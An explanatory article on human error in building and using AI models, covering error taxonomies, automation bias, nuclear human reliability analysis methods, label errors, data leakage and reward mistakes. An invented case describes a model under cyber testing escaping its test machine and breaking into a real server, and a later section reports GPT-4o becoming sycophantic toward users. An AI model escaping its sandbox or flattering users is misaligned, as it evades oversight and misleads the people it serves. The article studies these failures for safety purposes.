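# Human error in building AI models and in reading their outputs

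## What counts as human error in work with AI?

Human error is an action, omission or judgement, made without intent to harm, that fails to achieve what the person intended or what the task required. Psychologists and engineers have studied it closely since the Second World War, first in aircraft and later in nuclear plants, chemical plants and hospitals. They have developed terms to describe it and many methods for predicting it, and they have argued for several decades about whether the term "human error" does more harm than good.

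Artificial intelligence (AI) creates new opportunities for human error. People who build and test AI models can set up a trial badly or misread its result. Many more people use the models' outputs, and they can follow an output that is wrong or dismiss one that is right.

### Two invented cases

An AI company tests whether its new model can break into computer systems by letting it attack mock targets. The model has instructions to attack only those targets, and the team lead assumes it will leave everything else alone. An engineer prepares the test machine from a template that another team wrote a year earlier for ordinary software testing. The template leaves internet access on because ordinary tests need it. Step nine of the engineer's checklist is to turn it off, but a colleague phones him after step eight, and he resumes at step ten. The rules require a second engineer to inspect the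 settings, but the team is behind schedule, and the second engineer signs without looking, as others have for months. Overnight the model breaks into a real company's server.

In the other case, a doctor on a night shift sees a man with chest pain, a cough and a fast pulse. The hospital's software runs an AI model over his record and displays a likely diagnosis at the top of the screen, above the notes. The doctor cannot remember it ever being wrong. Tonight it displays pneumonia. The notes mention a long flight and a swollen calf, which point to a blood clot in the lungs, but the doctor sees that pneumonia fits the cough and looks no further. She prescribes penicillin. The man has a penicillin allergy on file, but the software, which normally warns of allergies, displays no warning. She means to book him a check-up in two days but clicks "two weeks" in the menu.

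Safety engineering developed around the operator, the person who runs a hazardous system while it is working, such as a pilot or a control-room technician. Neither the engineer nor the doctor is an operator in this sense. The engineer is a developer or tester, someone who builds a model or who sets up and judges its trials. The doctor is an end user, who acts on the model's output but did not help build the model. The engineer works from a checklist, as many operators do, while the doctor relies on a screen and her own judgement.

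### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The best-known way of sorting such failures comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Understanding adverse events* (1995) separates failures of execution from failures of planning. A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the examples of pressing the wrong button and reading the wrong gauge. A lapse is a forgotten step. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. Reason divided mistakes into rule-based ones, where someone misapplies a good rule or applies a bad one, and knowledge-based ones, where no ready rule exists and the person reasons from incomplete knowledge.

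Violations, unlike other human failures, are deliberate. HSE describes them as usually well-meant, with people cutting corners to get the job done. *Understanding human failure*, a sheet from a safety-leadership toolkit, sorts violations into routine, situational and exceptional. Reason's scheme treats them as separate from errors. The broader definition at the start of this section includes well-meant violations, because the person did not do what the rule required, but excludes sabotage.

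*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups lapses with mistakes as errors of planning, whereas Reason classed lapses as errors of execution. The choice of remedy depends on this classification. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen to practised people doing familiar work without much attention, but better design can make them rarer. Training on good procedures is the main defence against mistakes. The engineer already knew about step nine, so a course on network security would not help him much.

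Mistakes are also harder to spot. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that they can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may still dispute them once they are discovered. The doctor might catch her "two weeks" by glancing at the booking, but she wouldn't learn from it that she is treating the wrong disease.

In *Human error* (2000), Reason also distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a system. Latent conditions are created by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can exist for years before they cause harm. They can provoke errors, for example through time pressure or fatigue, and create lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody can trust. The steps of the two cases fall into these categories as follows.

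| Step | Who | Type | Active or latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a template with internet access on | Another team, a year earlier | Sound decision for its first purpose | Latent |
| Relies on the model to keep to the mock targets | Team lead | Mistake | Latent |
| Skips step nine after a phone call | Engineer | Lapse | Active |
| Signs the check without looking | Second engineer | Routine violation | Active |
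| Chooses a screen that puts the diagnosis above the notes | Hospital or software maker | Design decision, perhaps a mistake | Latent |
| Treats the patient for pneumonia | Doctor | Mistake | Active |
| Prescribes penicillin without opening the allergy record | Doctor | Lapse or mistake | Active |
| Clicks "two weeks" for "two days" | Doctor | Slip | Active |

Reason states that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken, so the template can appear in a table of errors even if the decision behind it was not a mistake. The penicillin error was a lapse if the doctor forgot to check, but a mistake if she reasoned that no warning meant no allergy. An investigator would have to ask her which it was, and HSE cautions that some errors will not fit a single category.

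Reason's Swiss cheese model describes how these pieces combine. Each defence is a slice with holes that open, close and move, and harm gets through when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the older models that safety science has outgrown, because it treats failure as random. That is slightly unfair to Reason, who wrote in the article describing the model that mishaps are far from random and fall into recurrent patterns. Still, the image suggests bad luck, and luck is only part of the first case. A late schedule could both rush the engineer and make the second check perfunctory, so that one cause opens two holes.

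Whether an error is active or latent also depends on whose work is being examined. Kroll and colleagues describe a real case in which developers built a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure hid it. This was a mistake by the developers, but it was a latent condition for anyone who later relied on the scores, because it was in place before they looked at any patients.

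### Bias, complacency and the model's own mistake

Automation bias may be part of the reason a competent doctor made this mistake and overlooked a swollen calf. It is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for information and judgement. Like other cognitive biases, it systematically leads people to judge in ways that depart from the evidence or from sound inference. The evidence for a clot was on the doctor's screen, but she stopped looking once she had an answer.

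Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked. It concerns how closely a person watches the system over time, while automation bias concerns how much weight they give its output when making a decision. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined what happened when a decision aid failed for the first time after a run of correct performance. They linked failures where the aid gave wrong advice to automation bias, and failures where it gave no advice to complacency.

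In the use of automation, researchers call it a commission error when someone acts on a wrong output, as the doctor does with the pneumonia, and an omission error when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the allergy. Both terms also have an older, wider sense, which Xiao and colleagues trace to the reliability researcher Alan Swain. In that sense, commission is doing something incorrect or unnecessary, and omission is failing to do something required. The engineer's skipped step is an omission only in Swain's sense, since no automated system was supposed to warn him.

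Pairing bias with commission and complacency with omission may be too neat. If the doctor took the missing warning as a sign that penicillin was safe, she treated silence as advice, which looks more like bias than complacency. If she was busy with three other patients and had stopped watching the warning panel weeks ago, complacency is the better word. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, noted that researchers had usually considered the two separately, and proposed a single model that explains both in terms of attention. It reported that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as on a hospital night shift.

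The model's own failures are separate from these human errors and need their own name. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves "mistakes" for cases where an AI system's outputs directly cause harm and the system did not know that they would. Its example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out by overloading it. The paper distinguishes mistakes from misuse, where a user intends the harm, and from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The model made a mistake in this sense when it gave the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor made an error by accepting it. In the first case, we would need to know more about the model to say whether its break-in was a mistake or misalignment, but the engineer's lapse is the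 same either way.

Distinguishing the two failures matters because harm often requires both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses this to argue for AI assistance, because when a person and an AI both look for hazards, the pair fails only if both miss the same one. In its illustration, a person who catches 80% of hazards and a weak AI that catches 60% together miss only 8% (20% of 40%). This calculation assumes that the person's misses are independent of the AI's. The doctor read the model's answer before the notes, so she was most likely to miss the clot when the model missed it. Reliability engineers call this dependence. At the extreme, a doctor who always adopted the AI's verdict would miss 40% of hazards, twice as many as she would miss alone.

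### The case against "human error"

An investigator could close both files by concluding that the engineer forgot a step and the doctor did not read the notes. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of some sixty years of work on human error, argues that investigators stop at this point far too often. Common estimates across safety-critical industries attribute 50–90% of accidents to human failure, and the US road safety agency attributed 94% of crashes to the driver. According to the review, people use such figures to justify replacing humans with automation, or tightening the rules and punishing those who break them. Blaming "the last person to touch the system" is simple and cheap, suits managers and courts, and lets the organisation carry on as before.

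What counts as error also depends on who has rules to break. Anyone can judge the engineer against his checklist. His team lead, who set the schedule, has no checklist, so the schedule looks like a reasonable trade-off between speed and care. Read and colleagues point out that frontline workers make the same sort of trade-offs, but that the rules around them make this hard to see.

Hindsight also affects what people call an error. The doctor may have read the diagnosis first and skimmed the notes on every earlier night, when the model was right and the patients recovered. By the definition at the start of this section, she made no error on those nights, although she was doing the same thing. Her behaviour counts as an error only when the outcome is bad, and Read and colleagues note that people blame more readily when the harm is worse.

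*To Err is Human* (2000), an influential American report on patient safety, points out that blaming an individual leaves the contributing factors in place, so the same error is likely to recur. If the hospital disciplines the doctor, for example, her replacement will still use the same screen. Read and colleagues object that the report itself kept attention on individual staff by conflating medical harm with medical error.

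Kroll and colleagues make the same complaint about AI. They think much current safety work either focuses on the model as a component, through benchmarks, filters and adversarial testing, or leaves operators and users to notice danger. They say this launders responsibility onto frontline developers and the people who use the tools. A small example would be a line under the diagnosis telling doctors to verify every output. The hospital could point to that line after a mistake, but the doctor would have no more time to read.

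They also argue that many accidents happen when everything works as intended. Suppose that the engineer completes every step and his colleague inspects every setting. The procedure allows one outside connection, to a server that supplies software for the tests, and the model gets out through it. Nobody slipped, forgot a step or took a shortcut. An analyst could still attribute the error to whoever wrote the procedure, but allowing the connection looks wrong only in hindsight, and if that counts as "human error", the term means little more than that people built the system.

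The best reply to all this is a case described by Read and colleagues. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined a US Army Air Force laboratory and investigated why B-17 bombers had so many crash landings. The controls for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat together, and pilots under the heavy workload of landing were retracting the gear instead of the flaps. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other, and the errors virtually disappeared. He blamed the cockpit, but he found the problem by working out exactly which slip the pilots were making. If he had concluded only that the system had failed, he would not have known which controls to change. In the engineer's case, the equivalent fix is a template that leaves internet access off unless someone turns it on, so that forgetting a step causes only an hour's delay.

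The reply has limits. Chapanis could change the lever itself, but a rushed schedule or a badly chosen training measure is further removed from the person who makes the error. According to the review, researchers have mostly studied errors by frontline workers and users, and know much less about errors by managers and designers. That gap is a problem for AI because developers' choices affect every hospital that buys the software.

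Read and colleagues find three camps in their own field. Some people keep the term "human error" because they want to learn from errors, some use it for convenience with outsiders but do not believe in the simple version, and some have dropped it. Read and colleagues expect the last group to grow. They conclude that the concept has advanced the understanding of behaviour but remains elusive, and that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems. They advise rejecting human error as a cause of accidents and using neutral words such as "decision" or "event". Yet they also recommend that analysts keep predicting errors to improve designs, roughly as Chapanis did. They are warier of quantifying those predictions, and cite earlier authors who would have analysts identify possible errors without estimating their probabilities.

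## How do safety engineers estimate the chance of an operator's error?

Engineers in the nuclear industry have put probabilities on human error since the 1970s, though Read and colleagues are wary of doing so. Their risk models need these probabilities because leaving people out would amount to assuming that they never fail. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities along each chain. Some are failures of pumps and valves, for which there are records. Others are human errors, such as an operator failing to open a valve within the twenty minutes available, or a technician leaving an alarm wrongly set.

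Analysts use a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA) to find the possible errors in a task, estimate their probability and look for ways to reduce it. The human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities. If technicians should reopen a valve after maintenance on 1,000 occasions and forget on three of them, the probability is 0.003. Few plants have counted that carefully, and a well-run plant may never have seen the error. Analysts therefore divide the task into small steps, look for figures on similar steps elsewhere, and combine them to estimate the probability of error for the whole task.

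The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) was the first widely used method for estimating the chance of an operator's error, and analysts still use it. Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories was analysing tasks on weapon systems by 1962 and developed the rest of the method over the next two decades. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out the method in a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version followed in 1983.

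### A calibration, step by step

In one of the handbook's examples, a technician checks the settings of three comparators, instruments that react when a reading passes a set value. The analyst first breaks the job into four steps. The technician sets up the test equipment, then tests each comparator in turn and adjusts it if it seems to be off. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, describe at length how to carry out this kind of analysis for a whole plant.

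Next the analyst looks for possible errors at each step. Swain and Guttmann list omissions, commissions, steps in the wrong order, acts that are not part of the task, and steps at the wrong time. Later methods such as SHERPA have more detailed lists. The technician might choose the wrong scale on the test equipment. Swain and Guttmann were interested only in whether he leaves all three comparators wrongly set, presumably because a plant can cope with one bad instrument more easily than with three.

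Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a bad set-up at 0.01. A bad set-up spoils all three tests at once, so the analyst cannot multiply probabilities as if the errors were unrelated. If the technician could get each comparator wrong separately, also with a chance of 0.01, the chance of getting all three wrong would be one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), which is too small to worry about.

The technician may notice his mistake, which analysts call recovery, and this protects the plant. After a bad set-up, the first comparator seems off, so he adjusts it. Swain and Guttmann reasoned that when the second seems off too, he would become suspicious nine times out of ten and recheck his equipment. Otherwise, he will adjust the third as well. The chance that all three end up wrong is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001, a thousand times the first answer.

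They then refined the estimate by assuming that half of the bad set-ups cause a small error in the readings and half cause a large one. A small error looks like an instrument's normal drift, so the earlier reasoning holds, and this case contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005. A large error would make a competent technician suspicious at the first comparator nine times out of ten. If he let the first one pass, he would become suspicious at the second 99 times out of 100. This case contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000005.

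The last step is to reduce the risk and repeat the calculation. The plant could have the technician test his set-up on a reference instrument before he touches the comparators. If this caught nine bad set-ups out of ten, whatever their size, the total would drop from about 0.0005 to 0.00005. A more obvious warning for large errors would barely reduce the total. Such comparisons are close to the second purpose of the final version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which is to help users recognise equipment, policies and written procedures that make errors more likely.

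None of the figures for suspicion came from data. Swain and Guttmann say the nine-in-ten figure is their judgement, which they used because they trusted it more than their general formulas for such cases.

### When one person checks another

Those formulas deal with dependence, which matters most when a plant relies on a second person to catch the first person's errors. Suppose each of two checkers, working alone, misses 10% of errors. If they are independent, 1% of errors get past both. Swain and Guttmann thought full independence unusual in human work and defined five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, k is the chance that the second checker would miss an error when working alone.

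| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | With k = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, the pair misses (1 + 0.1)/2 × 0.1, or 5.5%, of errors, so the second checker catches less than half of the errors the first missed. Replacing the second checker with someone who alone would miss only 1% hardly helps, since the pair still misses 5.05%. Keeping the original checker but cutting dependence from high to low reduces the pair's miss rate to 1.45%. In the first of the two invented cases, the second engineer signs without looking, so dependence is complete and his skill at reading network settings makes no difference.

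The analyst has to choose the level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise a higher level when two actions are close together in time or space, when they serve the same function, or when the people have similar status, training and responsibilities. When in doubt, the analyst should take the higher of two levels. They give the example of a man who checks his own tax return. If he immediately adds up the same column in the same direction, dependence is high. If he adds it upwards instead, dependence is low, and if he waits a day, his second sum is practically independent of the first. But if he misread an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misread it again the next day, so a delay protects against slips much better than against mistakes.

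Dependence can also reduce risk. If a task requires two steps to go right and each fails 10% of the time, the task fails 19% of the time when the steps are independent. Under high dependence it fails 14.5% of the time, because the failures tend to occur together. Herberger and Boring (2016) note in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that an error could also make the next success more likely, a possibility the formulas leave out. For example, an operator who has just caught himself about to open the wrong valve may read the next label twice.

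Swain and Guttmann chose the constants in the table because they gave believable answers. They first tried placing the low, moderate and high levels at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from independence to complete dependence, but the jump from zero to low was too large, so they settled on about 5%, 15% and 50%. They called these values interim and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that analysts have used the values unchanged for more than forty years.

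Yang and Park tried to measure the levels instead. Student operators took a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, and the researchers measured how often a failure at one action accompanied a failure at the same student's next action. In the eight pairs of actions they list, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, well above THERP's low and moderate levels. But each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and every listed pair has at least one, so pairs that would have shown no dependence are missing from the list. They call the analysis preliminary. It also covers only one person's successive actions, so it provides little evidence about a colleague who checks them.

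Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that hazardous industries rely heavily on two-person and independent checks, and that confidence in these checks persists despite a lack of supporting evidence.

### From HEART to IDHEAS

THERP is laborious, since the analyst has to follow every step of the task. HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Jeremy Williams developed in Britain in the mid-1980s, is much quicker. The analyst picks the nearest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal probability of error, and then picks the conditions that make an error more likely. Every condition has a multiplier for its worst case, and the analyst judges what proportion of the worst case applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

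probability = nominal probability × product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

Suppose an operator returns a pump to service at the end of a shift. The nominal probability of error when restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking, is 0.003. The operator is short of time to notice and correct errors, a condition with a multiplier of 11. The analyst judges that 0.4 of the worst case applies, so the adjusted multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. Nobody independent will check the work, which has a multiplier of 3. Because the generic task already assumes some checking, the analyst applies only half of this effect and gets (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimated probability of error is 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03, or one error in about 33 attempts.

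The formula shows which conditions are worth fixing. An independent check would halve the figure to 0.015, and enough time would cut it to 0.006. The weak point is the proportion, because analysts can defend very different values. One who put the shortage of time at 0.8 would get 0.054, and one who put it at 0.1 would get 0.012. Multiplying also treats the conditions as unrelated, although a shortage of time is often why nobody checks.

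SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is simpler still. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the NRC and published its present form in 2005. The analyst decides whether the operator is diagnosing a problem (nominal probability 0.01) or carrying out an action (0.001), then rates eight performance shaping factors, including available time, stress and complexity. The basic formula multiplies the nominal probability by all eight ratings. Good conditions can lower the probability, whereas HEART's conditions can only raise it.

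This can produce nonsense. Take a diagnosis with barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10), extreme stress (5) and high complexity (5). The product is 250, and 0.01 × 250 is 2.5, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors are adverse, analysts therefore use a corrected formula, in which N is the nominal probability and F the product of the factors:

probability = N × F / [N × (F − 1) + 1]

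The diagnosis now comes to 2.5 / 3.49, or 0.72. The correction keeps the answer below 1, but the shape of the curve is not based on any experiment. Most of SPAR-H's multipliers can also be traced to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

Critics complained that THERP and its successors treat an operator like a component with a failure rate and adjust for the circumstances afterwards. Erik Hollnagel's CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), from 1998, starts with the circumstances. In its basic version, the analyst rates nine working conditions and uses the ratings to judge how much control the operator has over events. Hollnagel distinguished strategic, tactical, opportunistic and scrambled control, and gave each a range of error probabilities, from 0.000005 to 0.01 for strategic control up to 0.1 to 1 for scrambled control. Ranges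 this wide are of little use for choosing between two valve procedures, but they probably reflect how much an analyst knows.

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC developed around the same time, deals with situations that mislead competent people. According to Dawson (2007), its distinctive feature is that analysts search for deviation scenarios as well as the nominal failure cases on which most methods concentrate. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why these scenarios matter. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because a gauge reading led them to believe that the reactor system held too much water, when it was losing water. In ATHEANA the analyst multiplies the probability of such a context by the probability of an error within it. A context that arises on one occasion in 100 and misleads half of the crews contributes 0.005, five times SPAR-H's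 nominal figure for an action, so an analyst who considered only the normal case would miss most of the risk.

About fifty methods existed worldwide by the time the NRC's staff started on their own replacement, IDHEAS. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe the version for everyday use. IDHEAS divides the operators' work into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and analysts look for ways each could fail. They separately calculate the chance that the crew does everything right but too late.

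Suppose that crews have 30 minutes for a task that takes them 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If their times follow a normal curve, about 2.3% of crews run out of time. If there is also a 1% chance that a crew fails for some other reason, the total chance of failure is 1 − (0.99 × 0.977), or about 3.3%. In HEART, the shortage of time would enter only as a proportion that the analyst judges, but with this method a plant can check the figures by timing its crews.

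### Where the numbers come from

Swain and Guttmann based their tables on nuclear plants and simulators, other process industries, military and industrial records, field studies, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. Their general estimate of the chance that an operator would skip a step or do it wrongly was 0.003. Williams never released all the data behind HEART's multipliers, so outsiders could not fully check them, but a later project compared the multipliers with thirty years of published research on human performance.

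Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, of the NRC's staff, write in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* that many of the older methods lacked a strong data basis, so their results can carry large uncertainties. The IDHEAS-DATA draft collects figures from a large literature review and arranges them in 27 tables. Twenty cover the effects of single factors, such as noise, fatigue, interruptions or unfamiliar scenarios. Others cover the lowest error rates people achieve, combinations of factors, task times, dependence and recovery. The figures come from nuclear operations and simulators, work in other industries, and experiments, but some still rely on expert judgement, as the older methods did.

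Better data are hard to get because the errors are rare. Plants report errors but seldom record how many times people did the same job correctly, so the error rate can't be calculated. In a simulator, researchers can count every attempt, but crews may not fail often enough to measure. Yang and Park used data from students because professional operators hardly ever erred on the simplified simulator. This gave them errors to count, but the errors came from people who do not run reactors.

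### Do the estimates match what people do?

Barry Kirwan ran the best-known test of individual methods and published it in 1996 and 1997. Thirty British assessors estimated the probability of error in thirty tasks for which he had real error rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI (Justified Human Error Data Information), a quick method that Kirwan had developed for the nuclear fuel industry. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the real rate, and no method clearly beat the others.

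This is better than guessing, but a factor of ten in either direction is a loose standard. If the true rate for the operator with the pump were 0.01, HEART's nominal 0.003 and its final 0.03 would both count as accurate, so we couldn't tell by that standard whether the adjustments for time and checking had made the estimate better or worse.

In a larger test, the International HRA Empirical Study, fourteen working crews handled simulated emergencies. The study ran with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) reported its pilot phase, and NRC (2011) published the results of the second phase. Teams of analysts using different methods predicted which actions would go wrong and why, without seeing the results. Their estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method was consistently the best.

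Fourteen crews are too few to test an estimate of a small probability. If the true chance of failure is one in 1,000, all fourteen will succeed 98.6% of the time. But if all fourteen succeed, a failure rate as high as 19% is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% level. The researchers could therefore learn most from the difficult actions, from how a team ranked the actions, and from whether it had foreseen why the crews had trouble.

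The international study also could not show whether the methods or the analysts had caused the disagreement, because most methods were used by only one team. In a follow-up study in the United States, several teams applied each method to the same scenarios, so the researchers could separate the two effects and identify the parts of each method that analysts apply differently. In Kirwan's earlier tests, too, results had differed widely between people who used the same technique on the same task.

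### False precision

Critics object that HRA makes guesses look like measurements. For example, a THERP analysis of emergency ventilation for nuclear waste tanks after an earthquake put the chance of human failure at 4.2 in a million. Its figure for the first step, diagnosing the situation, was 0.0006 with an error factor of 30, meaning the analysts thought anything from 0.00002 to 0.018 plausible. With that much uncertainty in one step, the second digit of the overall estimate is meaningless and the first means little.

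Multiplication makes the problem worse, because the product of a few small probabilities is tiny. In another of the handbook's examples, three errors with probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 have a joint probability of 1.5 in 100 million if they are independent. With low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two, it is nearly 3 in 100,000, almost 1,800 times as high. The two results differ only because the analyst judged the connections between the errors differently. Swain and Guttmann knew this and advised scepticism towards any very low result.

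The usual reply is that a plant can rank its risks without predicting them exactly. In the handbook, Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities were adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Many practitioners go further and say that the main benefit comes from examining the task closely, and that the numbers matter much less.

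Analysts rank two operator errors more reliably when the errors' true probabilities are further apart. If the probabilities differ by a factor of three, an analyst would put them in the right order about 64% of the time, which is not much better than chance. If they differ by a factor of 100, the order would be right about 94% of the time. These figures assume that the analyst's estimation errors are as large as those in Kirwan's test, follow a lognormal distribution, and vary independently from task to task. Real comparisons within one plant may be more accurate, because an analyst who is too pessimistic about one valve is probably too pessimistic about the next, and the bias cancels out.

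Regulators add the estimated probability of human error to the failure rate of equipment such as a pump, and they compare the total with a fixed limit. A bias shared by all the human-error estimates does not cancel out in either case, so the argument that the estimates only need to rank errors correctly does not apply to these uses. Xing and colleagues concede that the uncertainties of the older methods are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

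Someone who distrusts the numbers could stop after identifying the errors, or use a method such as STPA, which uses no probabilities. For the technician and his three comparators, either approach would have revealed the main danger, that one bad set-up spoils all three tests. Neither would have shown that small errors in the readings account for 99% of the remaining risk, though that figure, too, depends on a guess about when a technician becomes suspicious.

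## What mistakes do people make when they build and evaluate AI models?

AI developers can make the same kind of error as the technician with his three comparators. They judge models mostly by sets of questions with stored answers, and when those answers are wrong, they mislead everyone who relies on the scores. Developers also choose the examples a model learns from and decide which of its responses to reward and whether it is fit for release. They have made well-documented errors at each of these stages.

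Most of the available figures give the share of finished items, such as test questions, that turned out to be faulty. That share is close to a human error probability if each item counts as one opportunity for error, but it leaves out errors that people fixed before the item was finished.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

An image-recognition model learns from pictures that people have labelled. Developers hold back some of the pictures as a test set and score the model by how often it agrees with the labels. If a labeller mistook a wolf for a husky, a model that correctly answers "wolf" loses a point.

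For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller counted labeling errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and paid reviewers checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, about 6% were wrong. The true rates may be higher, since the reviewers checked only the flagged labels.

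Mislabelling a few per cent of a test can change which model ranks first, because competing models often differ by less. For example, a test might have 1,000 pictures, 60 of them mislabelled. One model gets 900 of the 940 correctly labelled pictures right. It also recognises the other 60, but its answers don't match the wrong labels, so it scores 90%. A second model gets only 890 of the 940 right, but it has learned the labellers' habits and repeats 20 of their errors, which are marked as correct. It scores 91% and ranks first. Northcutt and his colleagues found that larger models were especially prone to repeat the labellers' errors, which inflated their scores.

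Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training data, so the test overstates how well the model will perform on new cases. Sometimes the cause is simple duplication, such as scans of one patient in both sets. A subtler form occurs when a developer fills the gaps in a table with column averages before splitting it into training and test data, because the test rows then influence the training rows. An input can also give away the answer. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure will seem very accurate if one of its inputs is whether the patient takes blood-pressure tablets.

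Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reviews that had found leakage in published research. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) lists 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by 2024 their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because reviewers have searched some fields closely and others hardly at all. Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked several studies in which complex models had supposedly predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older method. Once they removed the leakage, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

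Leakage is easier to miss than a wrong label because it raises a model's score, and a developer who hoped for a good result has little reason to question one. A wrong label often lowers the score, which gives the developer a reason to investigate.

Many developers build software on a model that somebody else has trained, and they inherit its flaws. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 reported incidents. The developers generally knew the risks well, but they often did too little about them when preparing a project and choosing a model. They also complained of poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance.

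### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

Chatbots learn first from large amounts of text and later from rewards. In this later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People design these signals and can get them wrong.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and his colleagues at OpenAI described a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the human raters liked least. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The error was obvious from the output, but the researchers were asleep while the model trained and found out only when it had finished.

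A badly balanced reward is harder to notice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and had changed the model's use of memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

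Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on signals that favour agreeable replies, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. One change shifts 20% of the weight to the agreeable signals, and the honest reply still scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. A second change of the same size, tested separately, gives the same result. With both changes in place, the agreeable signals carry 40% of the weight, and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. A team that tests each change only separately won't see this reversal.

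OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that user feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The mistake was therefore probably in how much weight OpenAI gave this feedback, which is hard to catch by inspecting the code.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems. In 2026 the organisations behind two respected benchmarks found that many of the problems were faulty, and a third benchmark failed an audit by a company that had recommended it.

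SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and tries to repair the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI curated this set in 2024 because an earlier version contained too many unfair problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

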